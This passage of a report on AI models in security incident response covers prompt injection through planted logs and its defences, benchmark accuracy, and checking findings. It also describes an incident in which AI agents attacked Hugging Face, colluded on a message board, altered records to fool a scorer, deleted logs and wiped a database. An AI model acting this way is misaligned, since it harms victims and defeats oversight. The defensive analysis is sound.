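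Deleting whatever looks suspicious can also remove useful information. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares point out that a malicious web address may be a distraction in a summary but essential in a list of addresses to block. Thornton found that removing all comments lowered one model's detection rate from 93% to 89%, perhaps because some comments had helped it. More selective filters may do better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which planted telemetry led agents to compromise the systems they managed. A filter that used the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without affecting normal work.

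A responder should keep the original evidence and can show the model a filtered copy. A message addressed to an AI is itself worth investigating, because few legitimate log entries contain one.

Teams can also test their set-up by planting a harmless instruction in a practice file, as Breitinger and colleagues suggest. If the model follows the instruction, the set-up has a problem, but ignoring it shows only that this wording failed.

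#### Read-only tools and no network

Removing permissions protects much more reliably against harmful actions. Without the file-writing tool, the attack in the second demonstration could not have put a false report in the investigator's folder, and blocking the network would have stopped the attack in the third. In Santos-Grueiro's study, a check outside the model blocked all 15 remaining unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests used for comparison.

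These limits are easy to undo. The program that ran Gemma asks the investigator to approve each use of a tool, but one click allows them all. A team that uses a hosted model can't disconnect completely, though a firewall can block every connection except the one to the provider.

The first demonstration needed neither write access nor network access. Read-only tools protect the investigator's computer and the evidence, but the model can still give a false answer that a person acts on.

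#### Checking against independent records

A false claim is easier to catch if the model or the investigator can compare it with something the attacker didn't write. When Breitinger and colleagues let Gemma view the photographs, it reported that the note contradicted them, but this worked for only one of the two models they tried. Thornton got the best results by giving the reviewing models the findings of ordinary code-scanning programs, which recovered 27 of 57 flaws the models had missed.

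Several records that agree may have only one origin. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that accepted a claim about a program if enough records supported it. The rule accepted 23 of 40 false claims because it counted copies of the same planted text separately. A version of the rule that counted each origin only once accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 40 true ones.

Adding more tools made the problem worse. In a further test, the original rule accepted all 32 false claims when it combined the output of three real analysis tools. Santos-Grueiro also tested each tool separately on eight programs, and no single tool produced enough records for a false claim to pass. Each tool had reported the planted text accurately, but together their reports made one source look like several. Grouping by origin again solved the problem, but it works only if the software has recorded where each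 item came from.

During a breach, a model may conclude that a login was part of an approved test and cite a log entry, an alert and a ticket. If the log entry triggered the alert and someone copied the alert into the ticket, the model has only one source. A record from a network device the intruder couldn't reach would be a second source, as would a phone call to the person who supposedly approved the test.

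A second model helps less against planted text than against a backdoor, because planted text needs no secret trigger. The notes in the second and third demonstrations worked on models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

### The least trusted input

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler proposed that people can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". A log that an intruder wrote is about as untrustworthy as an input can be, so under this rule a model that reads one would deserve no trust.

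The rule works well for permissions. Brauchler, of the security company NCC Group, concludes that a model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read or change anything sensitive. One way to do this is to have a model without permissions read the untrusted data and pass on only a number or a choice from a fixed list, so that planted instructions can't reach a more privileged model.

This approach has two difficulties. The evidence may be sensitive, as at Hugging Face, where the log contained working credentials. The model can also choose the wrong answer from a fixed list. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted their model's output to a few set forms, the best attack on summaries still succeeded 38% of the time.

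The rule is too strict for deciding whether to believe a finding, because a model that reads an attacker's text doesn't necessarily become as unreliable as the attacker. If a model that has read a hostile log points to a malicious file, a responder can open the file and check, and the finding is then as reliable as that check. Santos-Grueiro's system could accept 40 true claims from models that had read untrusted programs because it based its decisions on records outside the models.

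A finding that would help an intruder, such as a report that a machine is clean, needs stronger independent support. The intruder has an obvious motive to make a model report this, and usually less motive to make it report an infection. Reports of infection can also mislead, though, because intruders plant decoys to waste responders' time, and someone may plant evidence to frame another person.

The rule is too generous in another respect, because a model can misread a log that nobody has tampered with. The trust placed in the least trusted input is a sensible upper limit on what a model may do unchecked, but it doesn't measure how often the model's findings are right.

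## How accurate AI investigators are, and how to check their findings

A model with no backdoor can still miss much of what an intruder did, even if nobody has tampered with the logs it reads. In the tests published so far, even the best models have rarely accounted for a whole attack. Responders therefore need to know which of a model's findings they can check and how much work each check takes.

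### How much of an attack the models find

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models on the kind of investigation a response team faces. It reconstructs 56 attacks from published reports on advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who pursue a chosen target over a long period. Fewer than 0.07% of the 16.4 million log records generated for the benchmark come from the attacks. An agent receives three leads, two of them irrelevant. It searches the logs with read-only queries and writes a report that cites specific records for each of the attacker's actions.

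An action counts as supported only if the cited records prove it. For example, the record of a new file may give only a number for the program that created the file, while a second record links that number to the program's name. An agent that names the program has to cite both records. About 70% of the actions need at least two records.

The researchers also varied which logs the agent could search. It had all of them in some cases and, in others, only endpoint logs (from the computers themselves), only network logs, or logs that went back only a few hours. There were seven conditions and 370 cases in all, though the main comparison used ten of the 56 attacks to limit the cost. Agents lost no marks for actions that the available logs couldn't prove.

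On average, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions, but the citations in their reports supported only 25.0%.

| Model | Retrieved enough evidence | Cited enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
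| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 | 18–29% | 4–10% |

The four older MiniMax models lower the averages, which would be about 57% and 36% without them. But if the count includes actions that the logs couldn't prove, even GPT-6 Astra found sufficient evidence for only about 62% of what the attackers did. Among the 43 cases with at least three provable actions, only GPT-5.6 Sol ever documented every provable action in a case, and it did so twice.

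The scoring is strict. When Wang and colleagues gave credit for any related record, GPT-5.5's citation score rose from 41% to 51%. The scoring is lenient in another way, because it checks only the cited records, and a report could cite the right ones but misdescribe them.

### Why a stable average hid large changes

Wang and colleagues compared reports written from the full logs with reports written from endpoint logs alone, counting only actions that either set of logs could prove. The share of actions with sufficient citations fell only from 27.5% to 25.9%, but 35.5% of the actions with sufficient citations in the full-log reports lacked them in the endpoint-only reports.

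The average barely changed because the second reports supported other actions in place of those they dropped. Out of every 1,000 provable actions, the first reports supported about 275. The second reports left out 98 of these but supported 82 new ones, for a total of 259. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 24% to 44%, although its second reports supported only half of the actions its first reports had.

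A response team can't treat these gains and losses as equal. If a report stops mentioning the theft of a customer database and instead documents a harmless scan, its score stays the same, but the team is much worse off.

The missing network logs weren't needed to prove any of the lost actions. In 73% of the losses, the agent never retrieved enough records to prove the action, and in the rest it retrieved them but didn't cite them. One agent searched for a missing web access log but never retrieved the endpoint records that still showed which program had created the attacker's file.

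Some of the change may not come from the logs, because the comparison uses separate runs and an agent can investigate the same evidence differently the second time. A second run is worthwhile either way. Together, the two sets of reports supported about 357 actions per 1,000, compared with 275 for the first set alone, and GPT-6 Astra typically finished a run in about eight minutes.

### Accuracy on narrower tasks

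Models do better when they are given specific questions. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 exercises from platforms that train junior analysts. The exercises had 229 questions, such as whether the network traffic contains evidence of port scanning. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering an average of 82% of the questions in each exercise, but it got everything right in only eight exercises. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got everything right in five. The other nine models averaged between 7% and 71%. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Reasoner and three sizes of Llama 3.1.

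An early mistake often spoiled later answers. For instance, a model that fails to extract a malicious document from the network traffic can't answer any questions about the document. When the two best models failed, they usually gave a confident wrong answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did this on 11% of all questions and GPT-5 on 15%. A responder would notice if a model gave up, but might act on a wrong answer. The scores leave out refusals, because the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's guardrails) to make GPT-5 complete the exercises.

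AI models can make errors even when summarizing a finished investigation. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarize 50 real incidents at Google from the analysts' notes. Google security analysts then compared its summaries with the ones people had written at the time. In 211 comparisons, they found that the model had left out important details in 35% and introduced factual errors in 42%. One summary included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that a project's owner was improving security. The analysts found factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons, but in 41% the model's summary had useful details that the human one lacked.

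When analysts edited the model's drafts, two other analysts preferred the result to the original human summary 77% of the time. Part of that preference may reflect the study's design, because the originals were everyday work, while the analysts who edited drafts knew that researchers would examine them. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several analysts complained about the effort of checking the drafts' facts.

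Errors in a response plan are more dangerous because somebody may act on them. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) tried to reduce the number of useless steps that a model invents. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 68,000 incidents, most of them synthetic, and gave it current information about the vulnerabilities and addresses in the logs. The model generates several steps, predicts the outcome of each, and selects the one with the fastest predicted recovery.

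In their talk at the NDSS security conference, Hammar and colleagues (2026) reported that 8.4% of this model's steps were ineffective, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for OpenAI's o3, all much larger models. Recovery was up to 22% faster with the small model. It is attractive as a fallback because it runs on ordinary hardware, but about one in twelve of its steps was still ineffective.

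Hammar and colleagues proved that their method avoids useless steps if at least one of the proposed steps is useful and the model's predictions are accurate enough. During a breach, a team can't easily confirm that the predictions are accurate enough. The same model proposes and evaluates the steps, so if it wrongly classifies a server as clean, it may neither suggest examining the server nor predict any benefit from doing so.

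The newest model in these four studies is GPT-6 Astra. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2 or GLM 5.2, and *APTInvestBench* included no Claude or Gemini models. Newer models will probably do better, since MiniMax's citation score rose from 4% to 31% between M2 and M3. A team that wants a figure for its own model will usually have to measure it.

### Findings that are cheap to check and findings that are not

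If a model reports that an account logged in at 02:14, a responder can open the cited record and compare the account name, machine and time. This takes a minute, mostly to work out which time zone the log uses. The record may still be forged or the account stolen, but the responder knows exactly which record to examine.

Now suppose the model reports that the attacker did not reach the backups. No single record can prove this. The finding is true only if all the relevant records lack any sign of the attacker, so a checker has to establish several things:

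1. The team knows every route to the backups, including the backup server, its management console, the storage underneath and any cloud account that holds copies.
2. Logs exist for each route and go back to the intruder's first entry, a date the team may not know.
3. The intruder could not have altered those logs.
4. The searches would have matched the intruder's activity, even under an employee's account name.
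5. Somebody, or some program, examined every result.

If one of these fails, the team knows only that nobody has yet seen the attacker reach the backups. In *APTInvestBench*, the network logs alone were enough to prove just 37% of the attackers' actions. Even a perfect investigator could not have proved the rest from those logs, so finding no evidence of an action would have been little reason to think it hadn't happened.

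Many findings contain a negative claim that isn't obvious from the wording:

| Finding | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| This account logged in at 02:14 | One record |
| This program created that file | Usually two or three linked records |
| The attacker got in through the VPN | Records of the VPN login, and a reason to exclude other ways in |
| Only three machines are infected | Evidence about every other machine |
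| The attacker did not reach the backups | Complete coverage of every route for the whole period |

A negative finding is more useful when its limits are stated. One human-written summary in Kramer and colleagues' study reports that a particular project's activity logs showed no evidence that anyone had misused an exposed key. Because the summary specifies the logs, a reader can ask whether misuse would have appeared in them. For the backups, a model could report that it found no unexplained logins to the backup server from 1 to 9 May, and that the storage console's logs begin only on 6 May. The team would then know to investigate console activity from 1 to 5 May by other means.

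It is sometimes easier to check whether data was changed than to work out from the logs what an intruder did. If a backup's digest matches one recorded before the intrusion, investigators can rule out tampering with that backup whatever the logs show, but the intruder may still have copied the data.

### Checking citations and queries

A team can require the model to cite specific record identifiers for every finding. A short program can then confirm that each record exists in the preserved evidence and that one of the model's queries returned it. Wang and colleagues' software checked both before accepting a report. The check catches invented records but not misread ones, so a person still has to open the records behind any finding that the team will act on. Findings without sufficient records belong in a separate list of hypotheses, even if they are labelled "likely".

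The model should also save each query, with the log it searched and the period it covered. Ordinary software can then re-run the queries on the preserved copy and compare the results with what the model reported. This is especially useful for empty results, which may occur because the log is missing or doesn't go back far enough. Before accepting an empty result, the software should confirm that the log covers the whole period and search it for something known to be there, such as a responder's own login that morning.

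An agent may also have read only part of the results. In *APTInvestBench*, each response held at most 32 kilobytes, and the agent had to request any further pages. An agent that stops after the first page could report that an account logged in twice, even though the second page lists ten more logins. A program can fetch every page and count the logins.

Re-running a query can't show that it was the right query. If the model searched for logins by the backup administrator but the intruder used another account, repeating the search will also find nothing. Somebody who knows the organization's systems has to read the queries behind the most important negative findings and check what they would miss. A second model can point out possible gaps, though it may make the same errors as the first.

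### Sampling what nobody can read in full

Suppose a model labels 60 logins suspicious and 2,000 routine. The team has time to read all the suspicious ones but not all the routine ones, so ordinary software picks 300 of the routine logins at random for a person to check.

If the model wrongly cleared 20 logins, each has an 85% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 20 are left out is about 0.85²⁰, or 4%. A sample without errors is therefore good evidence that the model wrongly cleared fewer than 20 logins, or 1%. If the person finds three errors, the best estimate is 20 in total, but there could be nearly 50. The team should then stop relying on the model's sorting.

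Sampling works well for measuring how often a model is wrong, but it is a poor way to show that an intruder has gone. If the model misjudged only one login, and that was the one the intruder used to get back in, the sample would miss it 85% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the person would need to read 1,900 of the 2,000 logins.

The team can improve its chances by checking all of the most sensitive logins and a random sample of the rest. If 40 of the 2,000 logins involved backup servers or administrator accounts, a person should read all 40, plus 260 chosen at random from the others. At a minute each, checking 300 logins takes one person five hours, or five people one hour.

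### Testing on a past incident

Before a crisis, a team can test its model on an old incident whose outcome the team knows, giving the model the same tools and permissions it would have in an emergency. A private incident is best because a public one may be in the model's training data. Jajodia and colleagues reworded their exercises and removed company names for this reason.

The team should run the test more than once. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each exercise, and the results varied even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. A single wrong command could change everything after it. The team should also repeat the test without its network logs, which it may lose in a breach, and compare which actions the model finds as well as how many.

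Another test is to delete every record that could prove one known action, then ask the model whether the action happened. The correct answer is that the remaining logs can't settle the question. If the model answers that the action didn't happen, the team has reason not to rely on its negative findings, even if it did well otherwise.

Hammar and colleagues give a formula that shows how many findings a team has to check. If a team checks *L* independent findings and measures an error rate, the probability that the true rate is at least *ε* higher is at most

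e^(−2ε²L)

With 150 findings, the chance that the measured error rate is more than 10 percentage points below the true rate is about 5%. If 12% of the 150 were wrong, the team could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 22%. Findings from the same incident aren't independent, because one early mistake can cause many others, so the 150 should come from several incidents. The team should count errors and omissions separately, since a model can avoid errors by reporting very little. If the model reports something that the original investigators didn't, the team should check the records before marking it wrong.

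### What courts ask of machine-generated evidence

A breach may lead to a prosecution, a lawsuit or an insurance claim, and a model's findings may then have to withstand challenges in court. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule also covers an expert's use of AI to reach a conclusion.

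Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when someone offers an AI system's output as evidence without an expert, for example through an employee who typed in the question and printed the answer. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that errors may be hidden in the program and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707 that would apply the same standards to such output.

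Rule 707 is not in force. The proposal went out for public comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments and two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and other commenters replied that prosecutors and others were already presenting AI output without experts. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided to study a revised draft instead of advancing the rule.

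The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive reasonable notice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The U.S. Courts list evidence Rules 104 and 902, but not 707, for public comment until February 2027. Law360's undated *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

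The committee is also considering draft Rule 901(c), a separate rule on fabricated evidence. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the rule would cover more than audio and video, so it could in principle apply to a log file. A party that alleged fabrication by generative AI would first have to produce evidence of it, and the party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Gaps in the record of who had held the file could count against its authenticity. The committee had not approved this draft when it met in October 2026.

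A response team can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the model to find records and having an analyst testify from those records. The team should keep the model's version, instructions, queries and full output so that the other side's expert can examine how the analyst reached each finding. Tests on past incidents would help show that the method is reliable, or give the other side grounds to attack it. If the analyst can't support a finding without the model, the team may need an expert who can explain how the model reached it. For a hosted model, that expert might have to come from the provider.

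## Investigating with a model linked to the incident

An investigator is independent of a system if it isn't prone to the same errors and has no stake in what the investigation finds. An investigator that shares the system's errors tends to overlook them. Companies don't let accountants audit their own books for the second reason, because the accountants would benefit from some findings more than others. A model has no financial stake, but its training may incline it to excuse the behaviour of similar models, which could bias its report in much the same way.

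A response team may not know that its model is linked to the incident. When Hugging Face analysed its breach, nobody had yet connected the intruder to OpenAI. If the team had used an OpenAI model that accepted the logs, it could have been relying on a model closely related to the intruder. The team used GLM 5.2, which came from an unrelated company, so it got some independence by luck.

The outside researchers who investigated the incident a few weeks later knew about the tie and used the linked model anyway.

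### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They wanted to know what the agents had done and why, whether the agents had worked together, and whether the agents had tried to hide it. Their remit did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

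OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had improvised. The reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Two million tokens are about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, one person would need more than 60 working years to read them once.

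The reviewers therefore had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was involved in the incident, do most of the reading. They estimated that it ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The internal research model that OpenAI later withdrew ran the rest, and the reviewers had no access to it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

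The reviewers investigated twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the entries that seemed to show the behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, searched some transcripts further and wrote up its conclusions. The reviewers then checked selected excerpts themselves. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the work at first, as hosted models' guardrails had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the reviewers a version of the model without the filters.

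### Late corrections and a borrowed viewpoint

The reviewers list as one of their main limitations that they "heavily delegated [their] analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The reviewers checked what they could but had to accept much of the rest.

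The reviewers caught some errors late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered records described below, which they learned about only on their third visit. The reviewers think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

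GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers then asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to look at the case. It repeated the error and made it slightly worse by suggesting that the first account may have made the behaviour seem too concerning, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

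The reviewers didn't find GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. The model had already cooperated with other agents in work it knew was unwanted, and the reviewers worried that reading about this cooperation might encourage it to do more.

Still, they wrote that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. That seems right, and using a linked model was better than leaving most of the evidence unread. But some of their findings depended much more than others on the model's judgement.

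For example, to check whether their transcripts covered most of the activity on the message board, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and had an agent look for each author's transcript. It found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. A person can check any of these matches by opening the transcript. The reviewers also had to estimate when each action happened. They tested their method on about 139,000 known times, and its typical error was 12 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the software for this, but bias in favour of the agents would not have made the estimated times match the known ones.

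The finding that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people is much harder to check. It is a negative finding about deception, and it came largely from a model that had taken part in the incident and tended to describe the agents charitably. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they were investigating their own company's models. The reviewers therefore warned that they might have missed stronger examples.

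A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts. OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send them to a competitor, since it allowed the reviewers to publish only 30 excerpts of its models' original reasoning. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem.

The reviewers' own interests also overlapped somewhat with OpenAI's. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the evidence, the model and the credits, set the dates they could examine, and could remove confidential information from the report. They also knew that the experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from any cases noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions.

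### Records that the agents had altered

More than 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had altered. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, and they were looking for ways to mislead it. The reviewers found 96 affected transcripts, but they know their search missed some. Every alteration they found was a small test and easy to spot, and a more skilful one might have left no evidence.

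The agents also edited and deleted log files on the machines where they were working. This did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. The reviewers found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier transcript entry.

An organization should keep logs where the system they describe can't change or delete them. Because a compromised machine can still send false entries to a secure log, the organization also needs at least one record made outside that machine, such as a network device's record of its connections. It should keep records of the investigating AI system in the same way, since a team may later have to investigate that system too.

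An organization also needs to copy records before agents can alter them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by the 19th agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, partly because they had little reason to, though a copy from 18 July would have been less open to doubt.

### How much a second model adds

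If two models each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. Models' errors are rarely independent, because some questions are harder than others and developers train their models on much of the same text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

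p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together. If both models have a 10% error rate and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time.

The table applies the formula to yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models necessarily give the same answer.

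| Correlation | Both models wrong | First model's errors that the second contradicts | Errors among answers they agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model still exposes almost half of the first one's errors, so it is worth running. But a team that treats agreement as confirmation reduces its error rate only from 10% to 6%.

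### Measurements of shared errors

Researchers have measured these correlations in several fields, though not in the analysis of security logs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

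Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For *k* models with an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This comes to about 2.2 for the nine models, and adding more models with the same correlation could raise it only to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The study may overstate the problem, because it counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the items were ambiguous.

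Models also fail together on mathematics problems, which have definite answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GLM-5.2, on 330 problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2.3%, so a team can't estimate how often a whole group will fail together from how often pairs do.

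These results are also a reason not to rely on a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a vote discards a correct answer that only one or two models give. In an investigation, it is safer to have a person look at the evidence wherever the models disagree.

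#### Choosing the second model

Switching to a model from another developer may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models, using detectors that read each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

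The formula shows why a second model's accuracy can matter more than its independence from the first. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both are then wrong together 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 3.3%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and choosing a second model that is wrong only 5% of the time reduces it to 2.9%. In practice the gain from accuracy may be smaller, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors.

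Using a second model from a different developer matters more when the worry is that a model's interests could bias its findings. Two models from one company may have learned the same tendency to excuse each other, as the two analysis agents seemed to do with the malicious change. If the incident involves a company's models, the second investigating model should come from another developer, even if it is slightly less accurate.

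A team can measure models' shared errors on its own past incidents. If two models each get 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and five of those questions are the same, the correlation between their errors is about 0.44. For a new incident with no known answers, Gorbett and colleagues suggest the simpler check of asking each model about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both "the first login came before the password change" and "the first login came after the password change" must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

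### Checking one compiler with another

Computer security has a much stronger example of using one tool to check another. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect Thompson's compiler backdoor, which left no trace in the source code, by using a second compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have been built from its own published source code, and the check has three steps:

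1. Compile the suspect's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program, which is itself a compiler, to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The program from the first step will contain different instructions from the suspect because a different compiler produced it. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, both programs implement the same source code, so they should *behave* the same way and produce identical files when given the same code to compile. If the suspect contained Thompson's backdoor, the files would differ, unless the second compiler had a matching backdoor.

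The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as any malicious code in it doesn't affect the test. The suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input. A match shows only that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to check that code for malicious instructions. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

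Wheeler also answered an objection based on Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replied that two teams might easily make the same mistake on a difficult input, but two unrelated compilers would be very unlikely to acquire the same elaborate backdoor by accident. The check also involves only one piece of source code, whereas Knight and Leveson tested their programs on a million inputs.

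Two models that investigate an incident are much more like Knight and Leveson's programs than Wheeler's compilers. Both try to answer the same difficult questions and both may fail on the hardest ones, so a match between their reports doesn't show that they are right. Two sound reports can also differ in wording, order and emphasis, so a difference doesn't show that either model is dishonest. Wheeler's comparison works because the source code determines exactly what the output should be, and nothing similar determines the correct account of a breach. Customers also can't use the method to check the models themselves, because they can't repeat the training.

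A team can compare part of two models' analyses more easily if it asks for something narrower than a report. For example, it can ask each model for the identifiers of every log record that shows the intruder using a stolen account. An ordinary program can then compare the lists exactly and send a person any record that appears on only one of them. But this comparison won't catch records that both models miss. If each model misses 10% of the relevant records and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the second model will miss 55% of the records that the first one missed.

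## What an AI system may do during containment and recovery

A false finding does no harm until somebody acts on it. If an AI system can isolate machines or disable accounts by itself, it can act on a false finding before anyone has a chance to catch the error. How much a team should allow the system to do depends largely on whether the team could undo the action.

### Which actions can be undone

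A team can reverse some actions as far as the service is concerned but not as far as the evidence is concerned.

| Action | Getting the service back | What may be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Query a log | Nothing to undo | Nothing, if the tool is read-only |
| Isolate a laptop | Minutes | Evidence, if the attacker left a program that wipes the disk when the connection drops |
| Block a network address | Minutes | Whatever the blocked service should have done meanwhile |
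| Revoke credentials | Hours, since every program that used them needs new ones | The chance to watch what the intruder does with them |
| Shut down a server | Minutes | The contents of memory |
| Restore a backup over a live disk | Possible only from a copy of the disk | Newer data and traces of the intruder |
| Wipe a server | Possible only from a copy or backup | Everything on the disk that nobody copied |

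Even an easily reversed action can have permanent effects. A hospital can reconnect its pharmacy server in two minutes, but patients may already have missed doses. A little preparation, though, can make a destructive action safer. Copying a 500-gigabyte disk at 200 megabytes per second takes about 42 minutes, and the copy preserves the evidence if the original is then wiped.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how the organization has set up its systems. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of a small software company called PocketOS with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the call also deleted PocketOS's backups, which would normally make such a deletion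 recoverable, because they were on the same storage volume as the database. Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation, according to the same article. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, but that the business took 30 hours to recover.

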